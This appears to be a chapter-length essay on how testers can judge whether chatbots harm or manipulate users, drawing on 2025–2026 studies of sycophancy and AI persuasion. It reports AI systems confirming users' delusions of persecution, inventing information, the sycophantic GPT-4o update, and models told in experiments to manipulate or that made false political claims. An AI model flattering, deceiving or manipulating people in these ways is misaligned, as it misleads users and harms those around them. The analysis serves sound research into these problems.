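Letting participants choose the weights respects what they care about, but it doesn't help a tester judge a chatbot that has pleased someone by confirming a mistake. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Reasonable people can disagree about whether Mara's new evenings are good for her, but they are less likely to disagree about whether a chatbot is good for a man when it falsely tells him that his family is spying on him. Yet he may like the chatbot, trust it and keep using it. If W is defined as his approval, the chatbot has benefited him by that measure.

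### Approval ratings for distorted conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for users like this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the transcripts and summarise groups of similar ones.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements aren't authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. They found severe potential to distort beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

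Claude seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed with ones users already believed. In one group of conversations, users took technical glitches and coincidences as evidence that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and asked questions like "am I crazy?" Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain", and the users' stories became more elaborate.

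To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and the same was true for value judgements and actions.

The ratings diverged when the transcript contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. If the user had come to hold a false belief, approval was still above average. In the December conversations, most of these users kept believing it and expressed no regret, although some had lost money, damaged relationships or put themselves at legal risk. But when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, approval was well below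 average. Many of them immediately expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

One explanation is that someone who sends a bad message soon gets an angry reply, while someone with a false belief may never find out it is false. But the low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier used regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values. The classifier would probably have missed a user who sent Claude's message and never thought about it again. The high ratings for false beliefs don't have this problem. Like the charming chatbot's approval, they came from people the system had convinced.

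Sharma and colleagues point out other limits. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, each rating covered the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. If a user regretted something after closing the chat, the transcript would not show it. The high ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to defer to an AI system, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

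Companies train chatbots partly with preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models would steer Claude towards distortion. They generated 360 conversations designed to invite it, such as one where a user wants a conspiracy theory confirmed, and sampled 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting replies among its picks stayed about the same as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model favoured them. The model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither encouraged distortion much nor reliably discouraged it.

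The conversations were artificial, the program that graded the replies made errors, and its category of disempowering replies was broad. In one conversation, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the AI to decide what to do next. The program graded as disempowering a reply that only gave orders, starting with lunch. Many people would want that reply, and it has little in common with confirming a delusion.

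### Experiments on personal conflicts

Ratings of real conversations can't show what sycophancy causes, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases.

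Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

Participants who talked to the sycophantic AI about their own conflicts felt more in the right than the others, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants also thought the sycophantic AI gave better answers, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues also found that people who were told a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people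 who thought a human had written it, but were influenced just as much.

It is harder to say whether the sycophantic AI left these people worse off. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had at least judged the person to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been blameless, in which case the disapproving AI misled them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The one-point difference could therefore come from praise, criticism or both.

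In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng's team measured different outcomes, so the two results are compatible, but the newer result suggests that disapproval may account for part of the earlier effect.

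Ibrahim's team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. In another study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

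More sycophancy doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 398 people use one of four versions of the same model to discuss policies or get feedback on emails. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the versions' answers, the one instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. People may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery. The ordinary model also agreed with users most of the time already, so more sycophancy may have had little room to raise approval.

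### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI had to decide how far to trust its users' approval in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that it also supported users' delusions.

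The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April, then began withdrawing it three days later. It has since called the launch a mistake and said that it is responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

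In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who wrote that the old model's warmth had changed their daily life and that its removal "feels like losing a companion". Others campaigned online under the name #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of the 1,482 #Keep4o posts it analysed expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. Other users complained that OpenAI had disrupted workflows they had built around GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, also describes arguments about how much notice OpenAI gave and whether the replacement was ready.

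OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, but in January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, and that newer models let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It also spoke of "treating adults like adults". Some business customers kept access until 3 April, and according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers could still build on the model after that. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were building their own replacements.

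The sycophantic April version had been available for only a few days, so the protests don't show that people wanted it back. The 0.1% figure also doesn't show that few people would miss GPT-4o. As The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't choose it. And if the figure refers to all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered over 800 million a week by late 2025, it still represents about 800,000 people.

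Some critics discount the protests for another reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. This may be true of some users, but people also protest when a council closes a library they love, so attachment alone is no reason to discount a protest.

### One user judged by five standards

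Owen, another hypothetical user, notices that a colleague has twice mentioned a café where Owen eats, and that his own phone keeps losing its signal. He asks a chatbot whether he is going mad. It says he isn't, and that his sister and manager are having him followed. Nobody is following him. Over the next month he stops answering his sister's calls, accuses his manager in a message to the whole office, and spends £2,000 on security cameras, while giving the chatbot a thumbs up every night.

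| Standard | Verdict on the chatbot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Present preference | Benefit | He likes its answers and wants more of them |
| Later endorsement | Benefit | He is grateful that it warned him |
| Informed preference | Harm | He wouldn't want any of this if he knew the truth |
| Objective list | Harm | He has lost knowledge and his sister's company |
| Wellbeing scale | Either | He doubts himself less but is lonelier and more afraid |

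The first verdict depends on which of Owen's preferences the tester uses. Owen likes hearing that he was right, but he asked whether anyone was following him, and he wanted a yes only if it was true. The chatbot did not satisfy this second preference. A preference standard can therefore reach the right verdict if the tester uses that preference, but the tester then has to know whether anyone was following Owen.

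Endorsement is less reliable here, even after disclosure. If the tester tells Owen that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone, Owen may decide that the tester is part of the plot. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had come to see all evidence as confirming their theories.

Informed preference handles Owen's case better than Mara's. Mara's tastes changed, and two well-informed versions of her could disagree about the chatbot. Owen still values having a loving sister and has cut her off only because of what he thinks she did. If he learned the truth, he would almost certainly want her back. But the tester has to predict this, because the actual Owen may never accept the correction. If he is ill, even the repeated confrontation with the facts that Brandt describes might not change his mind.

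The objective list also gives the right verdict, but contact with relatives is a poor reason for it. If contact with relatives were the only item on the list, a chatbot that helped a woman recognise that her brother really was stalking her would also fail the test. The list has to include knowledge, because she has learned something true while Owen has come to believe something false.

The result on a wellbeing scale depends on what the scale measures and when. In Ibrahim's trial, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to either of the others. Owen might likewise report relief just after the chatbot tells him he isn't mad, but loneliness a month later.

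### Errors of fact and disagreements about values

A tester can show that Owen is wrong without deciding how much a sister should matter to him. He can ask the colleague about the café, have the phone repaired and find out what the manager was doing. Another user stays away from her father's second wedding because he deserted her mother, and her chatbot tells her that she did the right thing. She has all her facts right, so the tester can't correct her with more information. If he says that the chatbot misled her, he means that forgiveness should have mattered more to her than loyalty to her mother.

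A tester can tell the two kinds of case apart by asking whether the disagreement would remain if everyone accepted the same facts. Owen's disagreement with the tester probably wouldn't, but the daughter's would. A soft paternalist would allow telling Owen the truth, just as they would allow warning the man about the unsafe bridge. Overruling the daughter for her own good would be hard paternalism.

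Many cases combine both kinds of disagreement. Sharma and colleagues classify distorted beliefs separately from distorted value judgements, but note that a judgement of someone's character may belong in either class. They also found that users' distorted beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt. Whether a boyfriend meant to be cruel is a question of fact, but a tester who has heard only one side can't answer it. The tester can still fault a chatbot for saying that the boyfriend "is clearly a narcissist", because the chatbot didn't have enough information to know that.

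The conflicts in Cheng's imagined scenarios were largely about values, and the standard for judging them was the opinion of a Reddit forum. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular group, though they got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline. Even wide agreement doesn't show that someone who disagrees has made a factual mistake. Still, the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. If a participant hadn't realised how her friend saw the quarrel, a chatbot could tell her and leave the judgement to her.

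Religious claims are harder to classify. In another group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues treat as severe distortion, Claude emphatically confirmed that users were prophets, shamans or divine beings. Most believers would reject a stranger's claim to be God, but some communities recognise shamans, and many churches teach that God calls individuals to particular work. A tester cannot check such a calling, so if he marks it as a factual error, he may be replacing the user's worldview with his own. He can object to the chatbot's certainty, as he did with the boyfriend, without judging whether the religious claim is true.

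### In defence of these users

Even a clear factual error doesn't always leave someone worse off. Suppose a widow believes her husband felt no pain when he died, and her chatbot agrees, although the hospital's records suggest he did. A tester can establish that she is wrong, but whether she would be better off knowing is a question about values. Nothing she does from day to day depends on this belief, and she might reasonably prefer not to know.

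People may also want sympathy more than advice. After a bad day at work, someone may call the friend who always takes her side, even though she knows another friend would be more objective. Many of the people who chose the sycophantic AI in Ibrahim's study may have done so for the same reason, since they tended to say that it understood them, not that its advice was objective. Choosing sympathy may also do little harm. Naveed and Fain found no significant differences between their four versions in the quality of participants' final emails or in how often people changed their opinions.

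Outsiders can also misjudge what users are getting from a chatbot. Someone who read the #Keep4o posts only as signs of unhealthy attachment would miss the people who had lost a tool they worked with. Errors are especially serious when a user says that someone is persecuting her. Some people really are being stalked and often struggle to get others to believe them, and a chatbot trained to treat every such fear as a delusion would fail them. Sharma's classifier was within one severity level of human raters in over 95% of cases, but agreement about a transcript doesn't establish what happened outside it.

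### Where the defence fails

People can't knowingly trade accuracy for comfort if they think they are getting both. Participants in Cheng's experiments frequently called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". People also tend to say they want accuracy from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. So a tester who counts flattering falsehoods against a chatbot is often applying the users' own standard.

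Comfort is also a weaker defence when a false belief guides what someone does. The widow can grieve in peace, but Owen acts on his belief every day. He has lost a sister who loved him, and he can't weigh that loss against the comfort because he thinks he got rid of a spy. Someone who says the comfort is worth it to Owen is judging on his behalf, just as the tester is, and is more likely to be wrong.

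Validation that comforts a user may also harm other people. Owen's manager has to answer a false accusation in front of the whole office. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users acted on false beliefs they had adopted, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. When Cheng's participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

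Protecting the manager isn't paternalism, because it isn't done for Owen's own good, and Owen's approval doesn't determine what other people should have to tolerate. The manager can also describe the harm himself, and no chatbot has influenced his account of it. But a harm criterion limited to the person influenced would leave out the manager, so a tester has to record harm to others separately. Some losses to others shouldn't count. For example, a man may be miserable because his girlfriend left him on a chatbot's advice, but this shouldn't count because he had no right to make her stay.

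A company could try to keep a chatbot comforting while stopping it from confirming false beliefs. In one of Cheng's experiments, a warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but endorsing their behaviour did. This suggests that a chatbot could keep much of the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed and still tell Owen that two mentions of a café don't amount to surveillance. He may not appreciate being told this. Naveed and Fain instructed their accurate version to stay respectful, but participants still rated it the least respectful of the four versions.

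## Why welfare standards fail for political and moral persuasion

Owen lost his sister's company because of a false belief about her. Most political beliefs do far less harm to the people who hold them. Ruth, a hypothetical retired teacher, opposes letting the police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. A chatbot talks her into supporting it. She still has the same friends, pension and allotment, so a tester who compares her life with and without the conversation finds almost no difference.

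### What a changed opinion does to the person who holds it

The new opinion might affect Ruth through her vote. Suppose the policy would take away privacy that she values at £1,000, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it goes ahead. Her expected loss from changing her mind is then £1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or a tenth of a penny. The loss is the same whether the chatbot showed her sound statistics or invented a crime wave, so a tester who looks only at her welfare can't tell the two conversations apart.

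People can suffer serious losses because of their political opinions. A man who joins a violent group may go to prison, and a woman may fall out with her daughter over a referendum. But whether an opinion damages someone's relationships depends largely on the people around them. If a chatbot changes someone's opinion, the new one might end a friendship in one town and win them several in another, and neither result would show how the chatbot changed their mind.

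A defender of the harm criterion could look at the whole campaign instead of one conversation, but this would not show that persuading Ruth harmed her. If the chatbot persuades a million voters and the policy passes, Ruth loses the full £1,000. She would have lost it even if the chatbot had never spoken to her, because the other voters would have passed the policy without her.

The defender has a better reply if W is an objective list that includes knowledge. The lie about a crime wave then harms Ruth directly, because it gives her a false belief. This explains why the lie seems to wrong her even though she loses nothing else. But to apply this standard, the tester only has to check whether what the chatbot told her was true, and the other items on the list make no difference. The tester would also miss a chatbot that shamed her into agreeing without telling her anything false.

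### Ranking opinions means taking a side

The tester could score the opinion itself. If he decides that supporting facial recognition is worse for Ruth than opposing it, his test will count any chatbot that argues for it as harming her and any that argues against it as helping her, however they argue. The test then depends on his answer to a question that voters are still debating.

Asking which policy would leave Ruth better off financially would not keep him neutral, because it assumes that people ought to vote for whatever benefits them most, which is itself a political view. A rich woman who votes to raise her own taxes has made a mistake only if that view is right. People make the same assumption when they say that poor voters who support tax cuts for the rich are voting against their interests. As with the funeral insurance that Skwire defended, the observer may not know why someone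 voted as they did.

The standards based on Ruth's own judgement don't help much either. Every change of mind harms her if W follows her earlier opinion, but almost none does if W follows her later endorsement, because people think their current opinions are right. Informed preference works when the disagreement is about facts, such as how often the technology misidentifies people. But two people who know all the facts can still disagree about how much privacy to give up for fewer robberies.

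A tester can sometimes reasonably take a side. If a chatbot persuaded Ruth that women shouldn't vote, the tester could call this bad for her, and most people would agree. If it gave her the wrong election date, she would miss a vote she had meant to cast, which is a loss by her own standard. The objection applies to questions that divide the parties, which are the ones campaigns are most likely to use chatbots for.

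### Most of the people affected are other people

Suppose the policy would cost each of a country's 60 million people £1,000. Because Ruth has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the vote, the expected cost of her vote is a tenth of a penny to her and about £60,000 to everyone else combined. A harm criterion that counts only harm to the person influenced leaves out nearly all of the expected damage.

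The tester recorded the harm to Owen's manager separately, and he could try the same here. But the accusation against the manager was false and did nobody any good, so there was no benefit to weigh against the harm. Facial recognition might catch some criminals and also lead to some wrongful arrests. People who agree on how many of each to expect can still disagree about whether catching the criminals justifies the wrongful arrests. The tester therefore can't define a W that covers everyone without judging the policy.

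It would also lead to strange judgments about manipulation. A chatbot that used honest arguments to persuade Ruth to support a bad policy would count as harmful, while one that lied to get her to support a good one would not. Ruth might be glad of the good policy and still object to the lie.

### A sound argument that costs the listener

Moral arguments often ask people to give something up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether an AI could raise real money for Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that talked about something unrelated. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers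 instructed Claude to use concrete facts to explain what individual donations achieve.

The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p compared with the unrelated conversation, and Claude raised it by about 21p. If W is the money participants kept, Claude harmed them three times as much as the canvassers did.

That verdict is absurd if Claude persuaded them honestly, but the size of the donations doesn't show whether it did. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including arousing emotion and moving from small commitments to larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A tester would have to read the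 conversations to find out whether Claude manipulated anyone.

Suppose the chatbot is honest with Ruth. It gives her accurate figures on how a children's charity spends its money, and she checks them. She decides that the charity needs her £2,000 more than she needs a holiday, and donates it. She now has less money and misses a trip she was looking forward to. A wellbeing questionnaire may show no change, or a slight fall in the week she would have been away. By most of these measures she is worse off, even though the chatbot did not manipulate her.

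Amartya Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) explains why the enjoyment people get from giving can't fully account for gifts like Ruth's. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If the thought of sick children upsets Ruth and giving makes her feel better, she acts from sympathy, and helping them also helps her. If she gives because she thinks it is right, and expects to be worse off than if she had kept the money, she acts from commitment. Sen argued that economists can't make sense of commitment if they assume that whatever a person chooses must be best for her.

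In *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980), the philosopher Mark Overvold found a similar problem in desire theories of wellbeing. If a person's good is whatever she most wants, all things considered, when she knows the facts, then an informed Ruth who most wants to give her money away is best off giving it away. People do seem to sacrifice their own interests knowingly and freely, but this theory makes that impossible, because whatever an informed person freely chooses is what she most wants and therefore what is best for her.

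Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that couldn't happen unless the person existed. This includes Ruth's wish to go on holiday but excludes her wish that the children survive, because they could survive without her. The gift then lowers W, so it makes sense to call it a sacrifice. But Ruth may also want to be a generous person, and that wish does count. Whether she made a sacrifice could then depend on which of these wishes moved her, and how strongly.

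If W includes what Ruth wants for other people, the tester can't use it to see what the gift cost her. Leaving those wishes out of W would show the cost, but it would also make an honest appeal count as harmful.

He could avoid this objection by requiring both a manipulative method and harm. The honest chatbot would then pass because it used no manipulative method. This is a good reply, but the two-part requirement can also clear a manipulative chatbot, like the one that frightened Mara into going to bed earlier. Suppose another chatbot falsely tells Ruth that the charity's directors steal the donations, so she keeps her £2,000 and enjoys a holiday. If W counts only her money and enjoyment, this chatbot passes too. Barnhill's own wording handles this case better, because believing lies about where one's money goes is typically against a person's interests, even though Ruth enjoyed her holiday.

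### How the DeepMind experiment dealt with the problem

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's model Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation on public policy, finance and health. As a proxy for outcome harm, they counted changes in belief or behaviour, whether or not these were detrimental to the person. They ran nine studies, one on each subject in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India, with 10,101 participants in total.

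Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated proposals such as police use of live facial recognition, an end to tax relief for British private schools, and cash payments to Indian farmers in place of subsidies. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to have side effects.

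About a third of participants then read a set of cards that favoured one option. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one option. For half of these participants, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards favoured. They counted a belief as strengthened if a participant who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

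They also gave participants two chances to act. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the other studies, participants could ask to consult an adviser, and then either stake money on their investment plan or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

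The table uses odds ratios to compare the two model conditions with the cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the policy studies, 174 people flipped after reading the cards and 379 didn't, which gives odds of 0.46. Without the manipulative instructions, the model flipped 232 people and didn't flip 276, which gives odds of 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of about 1.83. Each cell gives the result with manipulative instructions first, then the result without them. A dagger marks results compatible with no effect.

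| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Donated, invested or paid for trial | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

The model affected beliefs most in finance and least in health. In health, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did when it had no manipulative instructions. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

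In the policy studies, the researchers also used a language model to check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those that disparaged another group tended to change them more.

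### What the policy results prove

The researchers assigned the side at random, so the model argued for facial recognition with some participants and against it with others. They counted every large enough move towards the assigned side as a success for the model. But if supporting the policy is better for people, the moves towards support helped them and only the moves towards opposition harmed them. If the better opinion differs from person to person, the model argued for it about half the time.

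All the flips count as harm only if W treats any move away from a person's first opinion as a loss. That standard would also count a good lecture as harmful if it changed someone's mind, and it wouldn't explain why strengthening her existing opinion harms her.

The proxy makes more sense in the other two subjects, where the participant's own savings or health would be at stake. A tester could ask a participant how much financial risk she is willing to take, then check whether the model moved her away from a suitable fund. To run the same check on facial recognition, the tester would have to decide whether she ought to support it.

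The policy results show that Gemini changed more minds in conversation than one-sided cards did. A company has reason to measure this ability, because someone could use it to manipulate voters. Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy and acknowledge that it may include honest persuasion. Their count of manipulative tactics is better evidence of manipulation, though the judge was much less reliable on borderline replies, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

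Belief change may also be a poor guide to what people do. In the policy studies, the model had a clear effect on beliefs but no significant effect on donations. In experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour, which included signing real petitions and giving money to charity.

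### What the large political studies measured

Researchers who study political persuasion usually measure how far opinions move and whether the claims used were accurate, but avoid the question of whether persuasion leaves people better off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

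Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence persuaded people more than models told to use stories or appeal to people's values. They moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% when told to use other strategies.

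False claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Models that made more claims were more persuasive and also made more mistakes. In the 2026 experiments with canvassers and debaters, which also covered British policy questions, AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a participant who did nothing but check claims would have had about 23 seconds for each.

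In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning participants to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. The AI persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, but in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the right. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both 2025 studies, the effects were largest among people who had opposed the candidate and in conversations about policies rather than personality.

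### Accuracy

A tester who used accuracy instead of W would fault the chatbot that invented a crime wave and clear the one that gave Ruth accurate figures about the charity. Both verdicts are right, and he could reach them without deciding whether facial recognition is a good policy.

But he would need someone to check the claims, because listeners can't. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

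Checking accuracy also requires judgement. In the 2025 British study, a language model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84, but that won't reassure voters who distrust fact-checkers. If chatbots that support right-wing candidates make more false claims, they will fail an accuracy test more often. This is fair if the claims really are false, but people on the right will want a say in who checks them.

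The tester also has to choose between counting false claims and measuring the share of claims that are false. Suppose one chatbot makes 30 claims, 24 of them true, and another makes 5, 4 of them true. Both are 80% accurate, but the first makes 20 more true claims and 5 more false ones. Someone who mainly wants voters to be well informed may prefer the first, while someone who mainly wants to protect them from falsehoods may prefer the second.

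David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, told AIhub that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A chatbot could give Ruth ten true stories about murderers the technology caught and never mention a wrongful arrest. Accuracy also offers little guidance when people disagree about values, such as how much privacy matters.

### Balance

Requiring the chatbot to present both sides would deal with omission, but the tester can't measure balance by asking users. In the DeepMind policy studies, Gemini had instructions to argue for one side, yet participants rated it 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective. They gave similar ratings to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

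An outside judge has to decide which views to include and how much space each should get. Few people would want a chatbot to give equal space to the case for slavery, so the judge needs another rule. Allocating space by the evidence requires him to decide how strong that evidence is. If he follows current opinion instead, he favours views that are already popular, and a reformer with an unpopular cause will see that as a bias against change.

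People also don't always want balance from a speaker. Readers don't usually complain of manipulation when a candidate's leaflet leaves out her rivals' best points. It is reasonable to demand balance from a general-purpose assistant that Ruth consults before she votes, but not from a chatbot that introduces itself as a party's campaigner.

### Disclosure of aim

The campaigner's chatbot could instead tell Ruth whose side it is on. This respects her as an adult who knows how to listen to an advocate, and the tester doesn't have to rank opinions or decide how much space each side deserves.

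But people can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still change their minds. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. They may have found its arguments good, so this isn't necessarily a failure of disclosure. But a tester who asks only whether the chatbot declared its aim will pass one that announces its party and then lies about the other candidate. Disclosure leaves listeners to detect the lies themselves, and the 2026 experiments suggest that they are bad at this.

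A disclosure rule also has to specify what counts as an aim. Training may give a chatbot a political slant even if the company never told it to favour any party. The company would then have no secret instruction to disclose, and anyone describing the slant to users would have to decide what counts as the political centre.

### Understanding the other side

Finally, the tester could ask Ruth to explain the best case against her new opinion. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of this called the ideological Turing test, in which people try to pass as supporters of a view they reject. The tester could ask Ruth before and after her conversation with the chatbot, and compare her progress with that of people who read material from both sides. If she became more convinced but less able to explain why anyone disagrees, the tester would have reason to suspect that the chatbot had narrowed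 her understanding of the issue.

This test would catch some one-sided conversations that an accuracy test misses, and it allows Ruth to reach either conclusion. It is more reliable than asking her how much she learned, since people can feel well informed after hearing false claims. But she might do badly after an honest conversation because she has never been good at arguing for views she doesn't hold. She might also do well even if the chatbot shamed her into agreeing.

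The test also depends on the assumption that a good citizen should be able to argue for her opponents' views. Many people would agree, but some religious believers think it wrong to argue against their faith, even as an exercise. A man who was jailed overnight because a facial recognition camera misidentified him may also see no reason to practise arguing for such cameras.

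## Whether autonomy-based criteria avoid paternalism

The accuracy, balance and disclosure tests assess how a chatbot persuades Ruth, not whether the result is good for her. A tester could judge the influence on Mara and Owen in the same way. This approach draws support from the common philosophical view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to form her own judgements and make her own choices.

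The proposal gives the right verdict in two cases that a harm criterion can get wrong. Under the proposal, the chatbot that used accurate figures to persuade Ruth to give away £2,000 did not manipulate her, although she missed out on a holiday as a result. The chatbot that invented a story about heart disease to frighten Mara into going to bed did manipulate her, although she slept longer.

A critic can reply that an autonomy-based test still depends on the tester's values. To say that a method interferes with a user's judgement, the tester needs standards of good judgement, for example about which emotions fit a situation, which reasons are good or which values are really the user's own. Someone has to set these standards, and it probably won't be the user. Whether the critic is right depends on what the tester means by interference.

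### Hidden influence

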